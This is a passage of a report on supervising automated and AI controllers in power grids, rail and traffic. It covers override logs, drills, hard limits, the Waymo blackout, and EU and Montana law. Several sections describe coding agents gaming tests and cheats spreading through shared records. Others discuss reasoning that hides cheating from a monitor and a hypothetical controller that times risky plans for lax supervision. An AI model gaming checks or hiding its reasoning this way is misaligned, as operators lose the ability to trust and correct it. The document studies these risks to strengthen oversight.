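A control room can fill in the accept-or-override table by combining its own records with simulator tests. The override log described earlier already contains most of the necessary data, including the instructions that operators accepted. It should also record indirect overrides, such as the signallers' reminders, and how far ahead each decision was made. Advice that expired before anyone looked at it needs its own category, so that suggestions like those the German dispatchers missed are not counted as rejections.

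Nobody has time to judge every case, so reviewers take a sample of the overrides and a separate sample of the accepted instructions. Suppose operators accept 9,400 instructions in a month and override 600. The reviewers examine 200 overrides and find that 67 were justified, which suggests about 200 in the whole month. They also examine 400 accepted instructions and find 13 errors, which suggests about 306 missed errors in all:

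Share of errors missed ≈ 306 ÷ (306 + 200) ≈ 60 per cent

Examining only the overrides would have shown that two-thirds were needless and suggested that operators trusted the controller too little, but it would not have revealed the 306 missed errors. The estimate is still rough because it rests on a count of only 13. Chance alone could put the true share anywhere from about 45 to 72 per cent.

Reviewers should see only the information available at the time, not what the operator did or how things turned out. Two people should judge each case independently, with "unclear" as a permitted answer. Errors are rare among accepted instructions, so the reviewers' own mistakes can badly distort the count. If they wrongly mark just 2 per cent of the correct instructions as errors, they add about 180 false errors to the 306 real ones. Where several answers would have been acceptable, they can rerun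 the case and compare the limits broken and the costs, as Wenskovitch and colleagues did with their simulated grid.

A month's sample will probably contain none of the rare errors that do the most damage, so the control room has to test operators on those errors in a simulator, as in the emergency drills described earlier. Trainers should also include correct instructions that look strange, because otherwise an operator could do well by rejecting anything unusual. If one instruction in five is wrong, operators will be far more watchful than on an ordinary shift, so trainers should spread a few errors over a long session. Even then, people who know they are being tested will probably catch more errors than they would at work.

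The results are more reliable for a control room as a whole than for any one operator. If eight operators each face ten faults and together catch 48 of the 80, the true rate is probably between 49 and 71 per cent. If one operator catches six out of ten, the true rate could be between about 26 and 88 per cent, which is too wide a range to judge that operator by. Some runs should use the controller alone and some the operators alone, to show what each adds to the other. Where a decision passes through several people, all of them should take part. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026), on automatic train operation, drew on simulations that involved several roles at once.

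Operators' trust is also worth measuring if their answers can be checked against the facts. Trainers can ask operators how many of 100 instructions from the controller they expect to be right on a calm night, and how many at sunset. If they answer 90 both times and the figures from reviewed cases are 99 and 80, their trust is about right on average, but too low for calm nights and too high for sunset.

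The control room should repeat these tests after each significant software update, because an update can remove errors that operators had learned to spot and introduce others. Some test faults should stay the same for comparison, and others should reflect the update. A second round a few months later would show whether operators' initial caution has worn off.

The catch rate has to be read alongside the controller's error rate. Suppose an update halves the controller's errors from 50 to 25 per 1,000 instructions, but operators now catch 20 per cent of them instead of 40. Operators then miss 20 errors per 1,000 instructions instead of 30, so fewer errors get through even though supervision has got worse.

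## Applying these practices to more capable AI controllers

The controllers studied so far change little from one update to the next. Load-frequency control still computes one formula, and SCATS still balances how fully traffic uses each green phase. A more capable controller could plan hours ahead, explain its plans in words and do the job better than the person supervising it. Most of the evidence on supervising such systems comes from driverless taxis and AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

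Decades of supervised automation show that people can keep authority over software that is faster than they are, which gives grounds for optimism about more capable AI controllers. Load-frequency control has long acted faster than anyone can check, but operators can still switch it off. British signallers still step in regularly after decades of automatic route setting. Australian operators ran much of their market by hand in June 2022 and then returned it to normal.

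The opposing argument is that those controllers were easy to keep under human authority because each had a fixed, narrow goal and no model of its supervisor. If a dispatcher blocks a shutdown at 5:00 pm, today's software solves the same kind of problem at 5:05 with one more constraint. A controller that learned from its own record could learn, for example, that dispatchers block fewer plans during a shift change. If its training rewarded accepted plans, it might come to propose its riskier plans then. Nothing like this happened in the grid and traffic incidents, but the controllers involved had no means of doing it, so those incidents are poor evidence against the possibility.

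### Hard limits

A hard limit protects people even if nobody understands the controller. Dublin's signals keep their minimum crossing time no matter who asks for less. This works only if engineers express the harm as a bound on something they can measure, and the controller cannot change that bound.

A controller that plans over hours can cause harm through a series of steps that are each within the limits. Suppose a battery fleet holds 4,000 megawatt-hours and has a hard output limit of 1,000 megawatts. A controller that sells at full output from 2 to 6 pm never breaks the limit, but the batteries are empty when solar output disappears. Engineers can add a second limit, for example that 2,500 megawatt-hours must remain at 6 pm, which leaves only 1,500 to sell in the afternoon. They would need similar limits on how fast output changes and how often plants start. They will still miss some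 routes to harm; in Spain, voltages were within the limits minutes before the grid collapsed.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes AI coding agents that cheat by rewriting test files or exploiting the code that grades them. A grid or traffic signal controller could similarly change a limit stored in a file it can edit. Separate equipment therefore has to enforce any hard limit, and the controller must have no access to the settings.

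A controller that explains itself well could also get a limit changed by convincing someone that the limit is too strict. Dublin's rule that nobody can change a minimum during a shift gives some protection against this. With a rule like that, hard limits carry over to more capable controllers better than any practice that relies on the operator's judgement in the moment.

### Independent measurement

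In January 2019, TenneT's controller and staff both relied on the same frozen reading, and comparing it with an independent one would have exposed the error. The error came from a dead telecommunications link, an accidental fault that has no tendency to make the controller look good.

Training that rewards a score can give errors that tendency. In reward hacking, a system earns a passing score by exploiting flaws in how people grade its work. Vaid studied this behavior in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could report the test or submit correct code that failed it.

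When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid found that the difference came from one sentence, which told the teams that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that weren't given it.

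A control room could create the same problem with an ordinary performance measure. A controller trained to lower Britain's skip rate, for example, could learn to use up batteries that would save customers more if saved for the evening peak. The control room would see the loss only if it measured cost separately.

A controller's own report cannot replace such a measurement, even when the report is accurate. An agent that cheated in Vaid's experiments could truthfully have reported that its code passed the tests, and only someone who read the code would have seen that the agent had broken the rules.

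Grid operators can check a controller's results for themselves because physical meters measure frequency, voltage and line flows. An operator who cannot follow an eight-hour plan can still see whether frequency stayed near 50 hertz. But a controller that cuts reserves too far will also keep frequency near 50 hertz until a large plant fails, so operators also need to measure the remaining reserves.

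If a controller advises holding the batteries until six because wind will fall by 800 megawatts, an operator can check the wind forecast and the energy in the batteries, but nobody can check in the same way whether the wind was the real reason for the advice. Vaid notes that written reasoning can omit the actual causes of a model's behaviour, and cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training made this worse. When they added a monitor of the agents' reasoning to the training reward, agents under strong optimisation kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it. A control room should therefore be wary of training a controller on whether operators like its explanations.

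Independent measurement matters more as controllers become more capable, and it still works when the operator is no longer more skilled than the controller. It requires meters that the controller cannot alter and measures that the controller has not been trained to satisfy.

### Approval and interruption among users of AI agents

Software developers already supervise agents that plan and explain their actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions, many of them with its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks before it acts, but users can let it act without asking.

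New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, did this for the whole session about 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.

In control-room terms, these users were moving from approval mode to veto mode. The rise in interruptions could mean that they had learned to spot trouble, but the change of mode probably explains part of it. Someone who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing it, whereas someone who no longer approves each step has to interrupt. The two groups also differ in other ways, since people unhappy with the agent had probably left before their 750th session. The Decoder, a technology news site, adds that experienced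 users set more ambitious tasks and that the product kept improving.

None of these figures shows whether users stopped the agent at the right moments. Nor does users' 93 per cent approval rate for permission requests, which the security newsletter Resilient Cyber calls the headline number.

The agent's median turn was also short, at about 45 seconds, although the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Developers can usually undo a bad change to their code, so a late interruption often does little harm. But a grid operator who interrupts a dispatch plan after 45 minutes may find that a power station has already shut down and cannot restart before evening.

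Claude Code's users also decide for themselves when to stop approving each action. In a control room, managers should make that decision for each kind of action, based on reviewed samples of the controller's work. Otherwise, individual operators may drift into veto mode for starting large plants as well as for discharging batteries.

### Override logs

A log of proposals, overrides and reasons helps people learn which corrections were needed. The logs in California and Britain affected the dispatch software only when someone decided to change it. An AI controller and other controllers working beside it might read the log directly.

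Vaid tested agents that could see each other's work. Agents that had seen a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted cheated 94 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for those that had seen only honest work. Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, also cheated.

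Agents that read the record may take an "accepted" label as permission and learn a method from the example itself. A rejection removes the permission, but agents can still learn the method. A log of blocked instructions could have the same effect. If an operator blocks a plan that meets its cost target by emptying the batteries early, the log entry still describes that method.

Vaid's other experiments suggest some remedies:

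| What Vaid changed | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| One teammate cheats, no warning from an honest agent | 61 of 80 |
| The same, with one warning | 12 of 80 |
| The same, with two warnings | 2 of 80 |
| New problem, same conversation in which the agent had seen an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem, fresh agent with only the first agent's notes | 39% |
| New problem, agent whose first problem had an empty record | 32% |

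A control room could keep the full log for people and give the controller only the correction, such as "keep 2,500 megawatt-hours until 6 pm", and a warning about the faulty target. It could also start the controller afresh after an incident. However, a controller with no record of its rejected plans may propose them again, which takes up the operator's time. Repairing the target is better than either approach because the bad plan would no longer help meet it.

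The results also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, so copying is not inevitable. In networks of 256 agents, the share that cheated grew from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. It is unknown how often such behaviour would start and spread among controllers of batteries or traffic signals.

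Override logs are also useful only if someone can judge whether the operator or the controller was right. If the controller is more skilled than the reviewers, their opinion of a surprising instruction is weak evidence, but they can still simulate the same period without the override and compare the costs and the limits broken. If the controller plans ahead, the comparison has to cover many hours, because an override at 3 pm changes how much energy the batteries hold at 7 pm. A method that treats every five minutes separately, like the British skip rate, would miss this effect.

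### Drills

Trainers can plant errors in a drill because they know the right answer. If the controller is more capable than the trainers, the trainers can still plant wrong readings and outdated limits, but they may be unable to invent errors as subtle as the controller's own. A team that catches six in ten planted errors might therefore catch far fewer real ones.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes one way to get harder test cases. AI agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' own authors graded the output. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. Because the graders had already worked on the same questions, they could judge more than whether the write-up looked convincing. A control room could similarly have engineers spend a week studying one difficult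 evening, then use it to test both the controller and the shift teams, who would have only minutes to respond.

A second AI could help the operator check. The reviewer in Vaid's experiments caught 171 of 172 cheats, but all of them were on a known kind of faulty test, and two controllers built on the same model may miss the same errors. Drills should therefore include errors that the reviewer misses, so that operators do not take a lack of warnings as proof that all is well, as FirstEnergy's operators did with their alarms.

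It is also harder for an operator to take over from a controller that plans hours ahead. Suppose the controller is charging batteries at 3 pm for a shortage it predicts at 7 pm. An operator who takes over without knowing this may see high demand and stop the charging. The controller should keep an up-to-date handover sheet that lists what it has committed to, what it predicts and what will happen if the plan stops now. Teams can practise with the sheet, and trainers should sometimes put errors in it.

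### A fallback that people can reach

A fallback is useful only if the system can reach it in time. Suppose a skilled controller can safely run a line at 980 megawatts when the limit is 1,000, but people need to keep it at 900 because they make corrections more slowly. Plants must reduce the flow by 80 megawatts before people can run the line by hand. At 10 megawatts a minute, this uses eight minutes of the time available for the takeover. As the controller improves, managers will be tempted to use more of the margin, lengthening the switch to manual control. They can prevent this with a hard limit based on what people can run, but customers pay for the unused capacity every day.

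The fallback also has to work when every unit needs it at once. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, learned this in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. In some cases, though, a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for an answer.

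In a January filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) stated that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The first hours went well, but at about 5 pm requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual number, answers slowed and some cars stayed stopped at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that cars froze mid-ride across the city.

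Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, including some in ordinary congestion rather than at dark signals. In more than 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. It also reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to count each stop as a separate car.

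In approval mode, a surge in requests can leave most of such a fleet waiting for help, as an invented example shows. Suppose 500 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute. That makes 250 requests an hour, and five remote workers can answer 300. If a blackout makes each moving car ask every 30 minutes, requests exceed what the workers can answer, and cars start to queue. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the system settles when only 150 cars are moving, because they make 300 requests an hour. The other 350 are standing still, and the average wait is 70 minutes. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for its actual fleet.

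Each car behaved cautiously by stopping to wait for advice. Bainbridge's condition for automatic shutdown, that stopping must be cheap and simple, held for one car but failed for hundreds on the same streets. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the software and the remote staff treat every car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had also knocked out cellular networks, and extra remote staff cannot help a car that has lost its connection.

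Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer of these requests. The second change removes some human checks. Those checks dated from a cautious early stage of deployment, and removing them is sensible if the cars handle dark signals as well as the 7,000 crossings suggest. But the change addresses only one cause of stranded cars. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026 stranded dozens of Waymo cars in the city's Presidio district, and that some ran out of power and needed towing.

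Operators of a grid or signal network should test the fallback with the whole fleet at once. If a thousand batteries were each set to wait for approval when prices looked unusual, they would all wait at the same time. Each battery needs a simple plan it can follow if no answer comes. Montgomery County's traffic signals gained such a plan when the county equipped junctions to keep time without the central computer.

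### What EU and Montana law require

The EU's AI Act requires some of these practices for "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14 (reproduced by activeMind.legal), the people assigned to oversight must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. On a power grid, a halt is safe only if a working fallback takes over.

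The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include safety components used in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and electricity, gas, water or heating supplies. Article 14 was due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but any intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

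Whether a controller is covered depends on what counts as a safety component. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, summarises draft guidelines that the European Commission put out for consultation until 23 June 2026. They classify AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not AI that only provides insights about traffic flow. They also exclude AI that forecasts electricity demand where other equipment handles the core safety functions. The high-risk entry applies only if national authorities have designated the organisation using the system as a "critical entity".

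In another of the European Commission's draft examples, an AI system forecasts grid imbalances for each 15-minute period under human supervision. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could lead to poor dispatch and affect grid stability, but does not classify the system as high-risk because the link to harm is indirect. PJM's dispatchers might disagree, since the demand forecast affects every solution they see.

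The July amendments make it harder to predict how the law will treat automated dispatch. They exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, but include any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Dispatch software searches for the cheapest safe solution, so it could be excluded or included. Its owner has a better case for exemption if separate hard limits keep a failure from hurting anyone. This gives companies a reason to install such limits, but it might also leave the most influential controllers without a legal duty of human oversight.

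The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is weaker. It requires anyone who lets a "critical" AI system wholly or partly control a critical infrastructure facility to develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised standard. The duty arises after deployment, and a plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies it.

An earlier version of the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* went much further. It required the ability to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, as well as annual review and testing of a policy that included a fallback. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that legislators removed the shutdown requirement before passing the bill.

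The enacted law also excludes technology that gives information or recommendations in natural language, if an acceptable use policy bans unlawful content. It therefore could exclude a language model that advised operators to cut power to part of a city. For other systems, coverage depends on whether the AI makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", a term the Act does not define. A utility that wants a tested fallback will have to adopt one by choice or under other rules.

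### Blame without control

Rules that require human oversight can leave someone to take the blame for a machine they could not control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compared this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator takes the legal and moral responsibility, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Green reviewed 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight the policies require. He also concluded that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable and shift responsibility away from those who chose them.

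In 2021, the procedure in New Zealand's control room told staff to "sanity check results" without explaining what to look for, and a faulty tool then contributed to power cuts. Anyone reading only the procedure would conclude that the operator had failed to check. A controller more skilled than its operator would make such cases more common, because the operator would be less likely to find the error but would still have approved the output.

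The AI Act addresses part of the problem by requiring that people have the means to understand and stop the system. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is not enough, because the Act requires providers to enable awareness of over-reliance but does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause it. For example, a dispatcher who understands over-reliance still cannot check 24 proposals an hour if each takes four minutes.

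The reply is that the objection applies only where operators have no real control. Signallers who reroute trains, dispatchers who choose between demand forecasts and engineers who lengthen walk signals all have real control, and their organisations would lose something if they left. Operators relieved of the duty to oversee the software would also lose their authority to object when it is wrong. Control-room staff in New Zealand used that authority when they told two distributors to ignore the tool's cuts.

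Green would require institutions to show in advance that the oversight they propose works. Control rooms can do this with drills. If only two of six teams catch a planted error in the time available, a normal operator can be expected to miss it, and responsibility belongs with the managers who relied on the check. If nearly every team catches it, an operator who ignored a clear warning bears more of the responsibility. Managers should record this catch rate before they give the controller its authority, because after an accident everyone involved will have reason to remember the check as easier or harder than it was.
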